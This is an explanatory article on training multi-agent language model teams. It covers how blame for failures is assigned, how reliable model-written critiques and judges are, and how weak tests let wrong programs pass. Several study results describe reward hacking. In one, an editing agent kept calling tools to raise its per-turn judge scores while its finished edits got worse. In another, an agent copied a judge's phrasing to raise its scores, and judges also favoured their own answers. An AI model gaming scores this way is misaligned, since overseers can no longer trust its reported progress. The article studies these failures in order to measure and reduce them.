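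MALT labels an output good if its value is above 0.5, then pairs good and bad outputs that had the same input. The planner gets one pair, with the sound plan preferred to the greedy one, and the coder gets one, with program C preferred to program D. The debugger gets two, from its work on B and on D. One run with the greedy plan passed because the debugger replaced the method, but the plan's average value is still low, so the planner is corrected without anyone having to identify it as the agent at fault.

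Each agent first learns from its good outputs. The verifier and the refiner then learn from pairs of outputs through direct preference optimization, which makes the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Motwani and colleagues report relative gains of 7 to 16 percent, but they compare a trained team that votes over three answers with one untrained model that answers once. With the same voting, training the team raised accuracy from 53.5 to 57.25 percent on the MATH benchmark, from 79 to 81.5 percent on common-sense questions, and from 87 to 90.5 percent on school mathematics. Without voting, the trained team did about as well as the untrained one.

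The labels are also noisy. If a critique leads to a right answer 40 percent of the time, MALT will still label it good in 35 percent of cases, because at least two of its three final answers will be right. More samples would reduce these mistakes but enlarge the tree, which already needs 39 model outputs per question for three roles with three samples each. A fourth role would raise this to 120.

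Some ways of using the final result take less compute. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that giving every agent the team's reward pushes training in the right direction but adds noise, because each agent's update also reflects random variation in the other agents' outputs. They reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline that ignores the agent's own output, which helped a team of nine agents learn faster. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates how the result would change without one agent's contribution. If a coder passed 70 percent of the time with a plan and 20 percent without it, the planner's reward would be 0.5.

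All of these methods need some runs to succeed. If every program fails, every value in the tree is zero and there are no pairs to learn from. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5 percent of a small model's early runs on several long tasks failed. When they grouped attempts at the same task, 85.6 percent of the groups had no successes. Yet 72.2 percent of the actions in failed runs contained something useful for learning, such as a valid step or measurable progress. A supervisor could reward those actions.

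### When do finer scores help?

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* with a single agent that edits film trailers. The agent has four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and Fine Cut, which involves adding sound and transitions. After training on results alone, the agent took an average of 65 turns on Fine Cut, compared with 32 to 38 on the others.

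The researchers trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B by GRPO on the score of the finished edit. In two other versions, Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored each turn −1, 0 or +1, and the average of three such judgments entered the formula

advantage of a turn = advantage of the whole run + *λ* × advantage of the turn's score

The formula compares a turn's score only with scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the same task, so a tendency to score one kind of task higher would cancel out. One version kept *λ* at 0.5 for all 50 training updates, while the other reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30, then trained on results alone.

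| Training | Choosing shots | Ordering | Trimming | Fine Cut | Overall | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.5% |
| Results only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores throughout | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores early, then results only | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 6.2% |

When trained with turn scores throughout, the agent kept inspecting footage and calling tools until it ran out of turns or space, often without delivering an edit. After update 30, its turn scores kept rising while the scores of its finished edits fell. It also used phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 25 percent of turns, compared with 19 percent after training on results alone.

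The scoring guide may have encouraged this. A turn that uncovers relevant information scores +1, while routine file operations score 0, so looking at the footage again could score higher than saving the result. The judge also reviewed only ten turns at a time, so each inspection could look sensible within its window even if the run never finished.

Using three judgments per turn didn't prevent the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

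score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging repeated judgments from one model reduces the noise but leaves the bias, and training can increase the score by exploiting the bias alone. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a defect-finding agent got higher scores by adopting the judge's phrasing, while its precision did not change.

Early turn scores helped most on Fine Cut, where they raised the result from 0.20 to 0.29. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because Fine Cut runs mix good and bad turns more, so a single score for the run is less informative. In the untrained model's runs, the judge rated 17 percent of Fine Cut turns good and 36 percent bad, compared with 9 to 12 percent bad in the other tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the ratings came from the same model that supplied the turn scores. Fine Cut results also depend entirely on another model's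 assessment of the video. The experiment had one training run per version and 26 Fine Cut test tasks.

Feedback that was even more detailed did worse. In another experiment, Gemini suggested the next action at every turn to a frozen copy of the agent, and the agent learned to match that copy's word probabilities. The agent's overall score fell from 0.28 to 0.04.

Rewarding each piece of progress only once can discourage repetition. In TRCA, a language model lists useful conditions, such as finding a required fact, before training, and no judge model runs during training. One part of the reward is given every time an action meets a condition, and the other only the first time. If a condition is worth 0.2 and the agent meets it three times, the agent receives 0.6 from the first part and 0.2 from the second. Using a mixture of the two, Zhang and colleagues improved scores on the WebShop shopping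 tasks by 6.0 to 12.6 percent over other training methods.

Developers who use a supervisor's scores can check them by replaying a run with some actions changed. In his survey of credit assignment, Zhang treats a judge's score as only a prediction of an action's value until someone changes the action and checks the score against the result. In the data science pipeline, a developer could restart from the saved files, replace some low-scoring and some high-scoring actions, and see whether replacing the low-scoring ones improves the results more.

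## How reliable are critiques written by models?

A written critique is harder to check than a score because it makes up to four claims: that there is an error, where it is, why it is an error, and how to fix it. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Current models usually get all of them right on short programs, but they are less reliable on long runs and on work that depends on background knowledge. They also still sometimes find fault with sound work.

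The function below should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It comes from QuixBugs, a collection of short faulty programs. The expression `a % b` is the remainder after dividing a by b.

```
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a recursive function that never finishes when given 35 and 21, because it calls itself with 14 and 21 and then keeps repeating that call. The paper reports that Claude Haiku traced this loop and moved the remainder to the second position, after which the function returned 7. The table compares that critique with three invented ones.

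| Critique | Is there an error? | Where? | Why? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last line repeats the same call forever. Use `gcd(b, a % b)`. | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The last line can divide by zero. Use `gcd(b, a % b)`. | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The last line repeats the same call forever. Use `gcd(b, a // b)`. | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The function doesn't check for negative numbers. Add a check. | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

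Tests would reject the last two repairs. The version with `a // b`, which divides and drops the remainder, returns 21 for 35 and 21. But the critique about dividing by zero would pass despite its false explanation, because its fix is correct.

### What the early studies found

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrects the setting to a video game. Labelers who could read the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. In summaries that people had written to mislead, labelers found the intended flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent without them.

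The models also seemed to recognise flaws that they didn't put into words. The researchers had a model write two summaries, then chose between them using either the model's estimate of how likely each was to contain a flaw or people's judgements of how serious the flaws described in its critiques were. The estimates led to better choices, and larger models did not close the gap. On an addition task, however, the critiques worked better. A model might also rate a summary as likely to be flawed because of its writing style, without detecting a particular flaw.

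In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and try again.

| Accuracy | GPT-3.5, school maths | GPT-4, school maths | GPT-3.5, common sense | GPT-4, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 95.5% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| After two rounds of review | 74.7% | 89.0% | 41.8% | 80.0% |
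| Reviewing only wrong answers | 84.3% | 97.5% | 89.7% | 85.5% |

For the last row, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. Without the key, the models changed correct answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain with the key doesn't come from good criticism, since even random guessing scores higher on a multiple-choice test if every wrong answer can be followed by another guess. A supervisor that reads only failed runs has the same protection against overturning correct answers as the models in the last row.

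Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to fix them. They collected 2,186 worked solutions to puzzles such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of five models, was right in only 53 percent of cases, either by locating the first mistake or by correctly reporting that there was none.

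The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was in its own solutions, without any explanation or advice. The model wrote a different version of that step and continued from there, which corrected 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected 5 to 22 percent, so the location was useful by itself.

Feedback on where a mistake occurred can help even if it is sometimes wrong. When Tyen and colleagues simulated less accurate mistake locations, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers spoiled on most puzzles once accuracy reached 60 to 70 percent. The best current models identify the responsible agent about that often in short runs, but a team of agents may not recover from wrong blame as easily as a puzzle solver.

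### CriticGPT and the cost of thoroughness

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to put subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors looked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts, then rated several critiques of each program. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings through RLHF.

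CriticGPT caught more of the bugs inserted into programs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems than people did.

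A critic that makes more claims will catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has three comments and a score of 2.0, and another has six comments and a score of 1.4. Adding a bonus of 0.1 per comment ranks the short critique higher, 2.3 to 2.0, but a bonus of 0.3 ranks the long one higher, 3.2 to 2.9. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. For a supervisor that only has to explain one failure, a small bonus is probably better, since each false complaint can lead to an unnecessary change.

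### How much have models improved?

Model-written critiques of short programs have become much more reliable. Farrag had six inexpensive models from 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review about a thousand short Python and Java programs. The models gave a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is there an error? | Missed 0.8% of faulty programs and rejected 5.9% of correct ones |
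| Where is it? | 99.5% of explanations identified the defect |
| How should one fix it? | 93.1% of fixes passed the tests, or 85.1% on the two strictest sets of tests |

Other models judged the explanations, so the 99.5 percent may be slightly too high. When the reviewers gave only a verdict, they rejected 3.7 percent of the correct programs, so asking for an explanation and a fix led to more false alarms.

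Farrag repeated a study by Jin and Chen in which earlier models, asked for the same three things, rejected an average of 60.7 percent of the programs labelled correct. With the same scoring, the six newer models rejected 20.3 percent. Many of the programs they rejected had real defects, such as failing on very large numbers, and correcting the labels lowered the rate to 5.9 percent. Some of the faults that critics appeared to invent in older studies may therefore have been real too.

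Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most of the work is correct. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, these reviewers would reject nearly all 10 but also about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of their rejections would be wrong. A supervisor reads only failed runs, which usually contain a real fault, but most of the agents in a run may have done their work correctly.

Models have also become better at locating errors in mathematics. A September 2025 paper was titled *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution*. A year later, in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was given the reference solution and found the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions. It also judged 97 of 100 correct solutions to be free of errors.

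Long runs are still harder to critique. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, the strongest model judged 81.6 percent of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8 percent of cases. A model that can do a task may also critique it poorly, as *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found when models avoided a kind of error in their own proofs but overlooked it in someone else's. MapCoder-Lite used only problems its supervisor could solve, which makes a good diagnosis more likely but doesn't ensure one.

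Reviewing real projects is harder still, because the reviewer may need facts that aren't in the code. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files for coding agents and found that two AI products, OpenCode and Claude, caught less than 4 percent of the problems that human reviewers raised. OpenCode praised one file for describing the folders correctly, even though the file referred to a folder that didn't exist.

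*SWE-PRBench* (2026) found that 19 percent of GPT-4o's comments on proposed changes to real software were invented, as were 42 percent of a Llama model's. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that agents told to find every hidden issue also reported many false ones, the same trade-off as in CriticGPT.

### Using tests to catch invented faults

Jin and Chen's method tests a critic's complaint by running the original program and the critic's proposed fix on the same inputs. It dismisses the complaint if both always give the same output, or if the fix fails where the original succeeds. On the Python programs, Farrag found that the method lowered the models' rejection rate for supposedly correct programs from 12.5 to 8.6 percent, but it also wrongly cleared 11 faulty programs.

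Showing the reviewers how the program performed on the task's examples helped less. It lowered false rejections by 1.5 points with the original labels and made no clear difference with the corrected ones. Tests therefore seem more useful for checking a finished critique than for informing the critic, at least when the program is short enough for a model to work through by itself.

The tests have to work. Farrag found that the published test code for one benchmark listed its checks but never ran them, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 faulty ones. A developer can catch this sort of mistake by first giving the filter a few programs known to be wrong.

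### Order, length and self-preference

The RLAIF researchers swapped the order of two answers and found that order had a large effect on the model judges of the time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared judges from 2024 and 2026 and found that order hardly affects the newer language models.

To separate bias from chance, they computed

excess = share of verdicts changed by the swap − share changed by asking again

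If 12 percent of verdicts change after a swap and 9 percent change when the judge receives the same prompt twice, the excess is 3 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call it bias only if they can be confident that the excess is above 5 points.

The researchers also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models are much cheaper, but the order of the answers affected the judgments of all eight. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent.

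Older studies found that model judges preferred long answers more strongly than people did. A developer can test for this, as Lukassen and colleagues did, by padding the worse answer and counting how many verdicts change.

Models still favour their own answers when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. Hiding who had written each answer made little difference, and removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them. A supervisor may therefore be too lenient towards a student from the same family, or one that has learned to imitate it.

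The usual remedy is to combine judges from different companies, which generally helped in the MP-Bench study. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, because judges often share weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts misled both language models and typed decision models.

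Letting the judges discuss a case may not help. Huang and colleagues tested copies of a model on school mathematics problems and compared debate with a simple vote. With nine responses each, voting was 88.2 percent accurate and debate 83.0 percent. The models were solving problems rather than judging them, but the result is a reason to collect verdicts separately.

A second model can also check each finished critique. This works well for catching critiques that don't fit the code. *HalluJudge* (2026) detected such comments at the software company Atlassian with precision and recall of 0.85. False comments that sound plausible are harder to catch. In *CRJudgeBench* (2026), 130 of 359 review comments were untrustworthy, and even a model with less than the usual bias toward trusting comments approved 78 more than it should have, so it must have accepted at least 78 of the 130 bad ones.

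### Does a known failure create a false culprit?

A supervisor is told that the run failed before it starts reading, so it may blame an agent that did nothing wrong. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested a related problem by giving a false note to judges that could inspect files, query databases and run code. The note said that an expert had already reviewed the run and found some requirements unmet.

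Across four judges and five datasets, false notes led judges to reverse up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts, and even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run reversed about 10 percent. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as the task required, but still marked the run as a failure. In most of their errors, the Claude judges had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

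The researchers also showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs that really had failed, with notes suggesting particular types of error. The model reported more types of error when given these notes, especially when they stated that an error was present rather than asking it to check for one.

These notes were false or unsupported, whereas a supervisor in a coding pipeline is given a real test failure. Two results suggest that accurate information about the outcome does less harm. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a typed decision model the outcome of each run and asked it whether each step had made progress. In a text game about household tasks, its scores depended far more on the kind of action than on the outcome, and actions that did nothing scored the same in won and lost games. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, GPT-4o named the agent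 at fault slightly more often when it was told that the run had failed.

Some judges label nearly every run a failure without being prompted to. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, classified 97 percent of runs as failures, including all 64 successful ones.

None of these studies measured how often a supervisor blames an agent that did nothing wrong because it knows the run failed. A developer could measure this by running the planted-mistake test suggested earlier both with and without telling the supervisor the run's outcome.

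Brown and colleagues' best remedy was one line telling the judge not to rely on earlier verdicts. With this line added, the note led the judge to reverse 5 percent of its correct verdicts, down from 18 percent. But the note also led the judge to correct fewer of its wrong verdicts, 12 percent instead of 30 percent.

Developers have little reason to hide a failure from the supervisor, because it needs the test log. But they can keep guesses about who was responsible out of the prompt and ask whether each agent's work was sound. MapCoder-Lite's prompt gives a bad plan as its example of an early fault, which might make the supervisor more likely to blame the planner.

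*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that a judge's earlier scores similarly influence its later ones. In the case it examined, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. MAPPA's developers proposed letting the supervisor look up its past scores to remedy its higher marks for regression, but this bias is a drawback of that approach.

### Training critics on whether their advice works

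A critique can be accurate and still not help the agent. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic on results instead. The system saves a run partway through, generates several critiques, and continues the run from that point with each one. Training then favours the critiques that led to better results. The agent doesn't change during training, so the critic learns what helps that agent.

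*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains the critic and the student in turn, because the student needs different advice as it improves. It scores each critique by looking at the first answer, the critique and the revision together, because a good revision isn't necessarily due to the critique, and a critique that reads well may call for changes the student can't make.

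Judging critiques only by whether the revised answer is correct would also reward the one that wrongly blamed the gcd function's failure on division by zero. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. The check should remove vague advice, but a false explanation that sounds relevant could still pass. Rewarding a critic for successful revisions also encourages it to give away the whole solution, which DeepSeek-V3 did in the team problem.

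Developers can also train the student to handle criticism better. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards useful corrections and penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one, which was the main problem in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A small model trained this way averaged 51.5 percent on three benchmarks after criticism, compared with 38.2 percent before training and at most 41.7 percent with four other training methods.

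### What people can still check

People can check a sample of critiques much faster than they can write them all. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors CriticGPT's comments to edit, and the contractors often deleted some. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs.

Critiques can also show people where to look for problems. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique gave the answer a low rating, indicating a serious problem, 24 percent of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of the answers. Most of CriticGPT's critiques of this data still didn't reveal a serious problem, so they weren't reliable enough to act on automatically.

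Comparing a sample of judgments with human labels also helps show how far to trust a panel of model judges. In *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws in what users give them, three model judges agreed with each other fairly well. They matched human labels on 78 percent of a 180-example sample, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

When reviewers check a supervisor's critiques, their sample should include work by agents it didn't blame, because they can't find the mistakes it missed by reading only the critiques that assign blame. They should also judge the explanation separately from the fix, before they know whether the repaired run passed. Otherwise they may accept a false explanation because the repair worked.

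## What happens when the supervisor blames the wrong agent?

If the system tests each repair, blaming the wrong agent usually only wastes computation. That agent tries again, the real mistake remains, and the new program fails, so the run never becomes training data. But some repairs pass even though the supervisor blamed the wrong agent, and the student learns from the misplaced blame. When a task has no test, the errors that a test would have filtered out can also enter the training data.

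### How a wrong verdict gets through

Suppose the supervisor blames the coder for the greedy coin plan and suggests working up from the smaller amounts. The coder follows the suggestion, ignores the plan it was given and writes a correct program, which passes.

What the student learns from the supervisor's mistake depends on which outputs the developers store, and this is unclear for MapCoder-Lite. Lee and colleagues write that the "final plan–code pair" goes into the training data, but also that they store "only the corrected agent input–output pairs". They report about 1,100 examples each for planning and coding, which fits storing both the plan and the code better, though both figures are rounded.

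| What the developers store | What the planner learns | What the coder learns |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and the program | To propose taking the largest coin first | To write a program that departs from its plan |
| Only the blamed agent's output | Nothing | To write a program that departs from its plan |

The coder learns the same thing either way, because its training input includes the plan. A coder that sometimes departs from its plan could rescue a few runs but may also depart from good plans. Storing both outputs does more damage, because the planner is then trained on the mistake that caused the failure.

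The opposite error, blaming the planner for the coder's mistake, is milder. Suppose the plan is sound but the coder makes a mistake in the loop. The planner rewrites its plan, so the coder has to write a new program, which may avoid the mistake. Such repairs probably pass more often than those that follow wrong blame on the coder, but the stored plan and program are usually both sound.

Sometimes a supervisor could reasonably blame either agent. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) traces 75.3 percent of observed failures in coding teams to the hand-over between planner and coder, where plans leave out details that the coder needs. If the coder guesses such a detail wrongly, the developer could usefully train the planner to be more explicit or the coder to guess better.

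A run can also pass without anyone correcting the mistake. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents asked to find how often New Year's Eve was snowy in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The web pages the agents extracted didn't contain the weather records. When the researchers simply ran the system again, it answered 30 percent, with a note that it had relied on general historical patterns, and the answer passed the benchmark. A filter that checks only the answer would keep this run, and a student model trained on it would learn to guess.

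### An illustrative calculation

We can use invented rates to estimate how many wrong verdicts end up in the training data. Suppose the supervisor reads 100 failed runs and blames the right agent in 54 of them, which is close to GPT-4o's accuracy on Who&When, and the wrong one in 46. The repair succeeds in 40 percent of the runs where the supervisor blamed the right agent and 10 percent of the runs where it blamed the wrong one.

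examples kept = 54 × 0.40 + 46 × 0.10 = 21.6 + 4.6 = 26.2

share based on wrong blame = 4.6 / 26.2 = 18 percent

The filter has reduced the share of wrong verdicts from 46 to 18 percent. The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Change | Examples kept | Based on wrong blame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 4.6 | 18% |
| Supervisor is right in 80 runs | 34.0 | 2.0 | 6% |
| Repairs succeed in 60% of runs after correct blame | 37.0 | 4.6 | 12% |
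| Repairs succeed in 20% of runs after correct blame | 15.4 | 4.6 | 30% |
| Repairs succeed in 5% of runs after wrong blame | 23.9 | 2.3 | 10% |
| Repairs succeed in 20% of runs after wrong blame | 30.8 | 9.2 | 30% |
| Repairs succeed in 40% of runs after wrong blame | 40.0 | 18.4 | 46% |

A more accurate supervisor improves the data most here, but how much the filter helps depends on the gap between the two success rates. In the last row there is no gap, so the filter doesn't lower the share of wrong verdicts. This could happen if the supervisor's suggestions contain whole solutions, as in the team problem, because almost any agent could then produce a passing run.

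The last row also has the most examples, so a developer who chose a supervisor by the number of runs it repaired would pick the one whose data contains the most misplaced blame.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

The calculation assumes that every program that passes its tests is correct. The CodeHacker study showed that the tests in common datasets miss many wrong programs. Better tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly revise the tests for contest problems, using programs known to be right or wrong to find the gaps. The final tests still accepted about 9 percent of the wrong programs.

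Even official contest tests can miss faults. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that scored 100 on the official tests for a USA Computing Olympiad problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors. One of its loops became extremely slow when many cows had the same strategy. When all 200,000 did, the program needed 40 billion steps and ran out of time.

Tests for real software miss even more mistakes. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,854 different patches, or proposed code changes, that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from software projects. They counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and a script showed it broke something that had worked before. By this standard, 26.1 percent were wrong, and another 37.3 percent were undetermined.

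Weak tests add more faulty examples to those caused by wrong blame. In the first version of the calculation, 73.8 of the 100 repairs produce a wrong program. If the tests accept a tenth of these, the developer keeps 7.4 more examples, for a total of 33.6. Those 7.4 contain a wrong program, and another 4.6 contain a correct program but rest on wrong blame, so more than a third of the kept examples have at least one of the two faults.

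It is less clear how much false passes harm training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that they don't average out like random noise, because a wrong program that passes weak tests passes them every time. He trained small models by reinforcement learning on 250 basic programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 100 per task). The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the models trained with the larger set were only 0.2 points better on new tasks.

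The SWE-Gym researchers also found no detectable benefit from adding tests that caught a quarter of the false passes. But in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), accuracy fell suddenly partway through training after the researchers mixed in problems from sources with weak tests. All three studies used reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the student copies the accepted program directly, so the effect could differ.

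Tests that reject correct programs cause another problem for a supervisor. In the SWE-Gym audit, 55 percent of the tasks had a test that could reject a correct fix. One test, for example, relied on a private method that wasn't in the task description. When a correct fix fails such a test, no agent is at fault, but the supervisor is told that something is wrong and will probably blame one anyway.

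The supervisor may also find the missing detail in the test log and pass it on. The repaired program then passes, and the student learns to produce a method name it could not have inferred. In the same study, models trained on audited tasks solved 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points more problems on two benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. MapCoder-Lite reduces this risk by using only problems that a stronger model has solved, which shows that the tests accept at least one solution.

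### Tasks without a test

Many tasks have no automated test to check corrections against. If the developer keeps every correction, all 46 wrong verdicts in the example enter the training data. Only about 26 of the 100 corrections would have fixed the run, so the student would learn from about 74 that don't work.

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a repair system that tests its repairs on programming and mathematics problems by running the repaired solution. For web browsing tasks, it replaces this test with a language model that reads the modified record and predicts whether the repair would have worked.

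Suppose this model approves 90 percent of the repairs that work and 30 percent of those that don't, again using invented rates. The developer would keep about 24 good repairs and 22 bad ones as examples. The result could be worse if the supervisor judges its own repairs, because a supervisor that wrongly blames the coder may also approve a code change that didn't fix the failure. A developer should at least use a different model to judge the repairs and not show it the supervisor's explanation.

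### How much is correct blame worth?

The calculation assumed that a repair is four times as likely to succeed after correct blame as after wrong blame. The closest real comparison comes from Luan and colleagues, who tried to repair 536 failed runs by three teams of agents working on web tasks.

| Repair method | Attempts | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Redo a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
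| Rerun everything with a critic's advice on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Rerun everything without advice | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Redo a suspicious step, with instructions based on the problem | 1 | 20.1% |

The targeted method repaired more than five times as many runs as redoing a random step, but it also gave the agents instructions, which the random method did not. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much from the instructions.

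A smaller experiment has the same limitation. Ma and colleagues, whose score combines an agent's Shapley value with its simulated improvement, tested repairs on 50 failed runs from Who&When. The success rate was 15.4 percent without a correction, 18.3 percent after a random change, and 37.8 percent after a targeted repair based on their diagnosis. GPT-4o wrote the targeted repairs from a report that named both the agent and the problem.

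Finding what to change matters most when the visible failure is far from its cause. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), an agent revised a robot's instructions after failed attempts. When the task was to hang up a tool, the agent kept blaming the final reaching movement, and the robot succeeded in only 7 percent of new attempts. When the agent also received the result of each step, it found an earlier error, and success rose to 90 percent. In another task, packing a syringe, the final position showed what was wrong, and the agent reached 90 percent without the step results.

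Choosing a good repair also helps much more in some tasks than in others. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, changed single actions in failed runs and let the agents continue from there many times. They compared a random change with the one that worked best in the agent's own trial runs. In a text game about household tasks, the selected change raised a 7B agent's chance of success by 71 percentage points more than a random change did. In customer service tasks with a 2B agent, the advantage was only 10 points.

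A stronger model did not always choose better changes for a weaker agent. In the household game, the 7B agent scored 25 points lower with changes that worked best for a 14B model than with changes chosen from its own trial runs. A change may rely on later steps that only the stronger model can carry out. MapCoder-Lite avoids part of this problem because the 7B student makes the new attempt itself, so the tests show whether the student can use the suggestion.

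Even a correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a successful repair. In Fine-MFA, Zhao and colleagues also gave five models the true attributions for their 270 failed runs. Each model took over just before the original error. It received either a basic diagnosis with the error's location and type, or a detailed one that added the evidence and explained how the error had affected later steps.

| Failures | Basic diagnosis | Detailed diagnosis | 95% interval for the difference |
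|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis requires images as well as text | 32.83% | 35.31% | −0.55 to 5.66 points |
| Text is sufficient | 28.64% | 28.00% | −4.32 to 3.04 points |

The extra detail may have helped with failures that required images, but both intervals include zero. On those failures, adding only the evidence recovered 35.45 percent of runs, the same as adding both kinds of detail. The study didn't test a wrong diagnosis or no diagnosis, so it doesn't show how much the correct blame contributed.

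Roughly two thirds of the runs still failed after a correct diagnosis. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna was given the correct diagnosis, that the original agent had chosen a plate instead of a plum, but still moved the plate. In another, Qwen3.5-27B corrected the original mistake and found a can it had to move, but put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. A filter would discard both runs, although the diagnoses were right.

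Even when the diagnosis is correct, adding a solution doesn't necessarily help. In *LEAF* (2026), robot agents retried eight simulated tasks after learning why they had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered in 93.3 percent of attempts when it received only the cause, and in 83.3 percent when it also received a repair that had worked in simulation. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 61.1 and 58.3 percent. In the logs, agents given only the cause appeared to adapt better to what happened during the attempt, but with so few tasks, the differences in recovery could be due to chance.

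### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a student on the repaired runs to find out what correct blame adds. An experiment with the controls that MapCoder-Lite lacked would start with one set of failed runs and repair them in three ways:

1. The supervisor chooses an agent and writes it a suggestion.
2. The system chooses an agent at random, and the supervisor writes a suggestion for that agent.
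3. Every agent tries again, without a verdict or a suggestion.

All three versions should use the same amount of computation. The third repeats more work per attempt, which would otherwise give it an advantage or disadvantage unrelated to blame. The developers should filter all the results with the same tests and store the same outputs from each repaired run.

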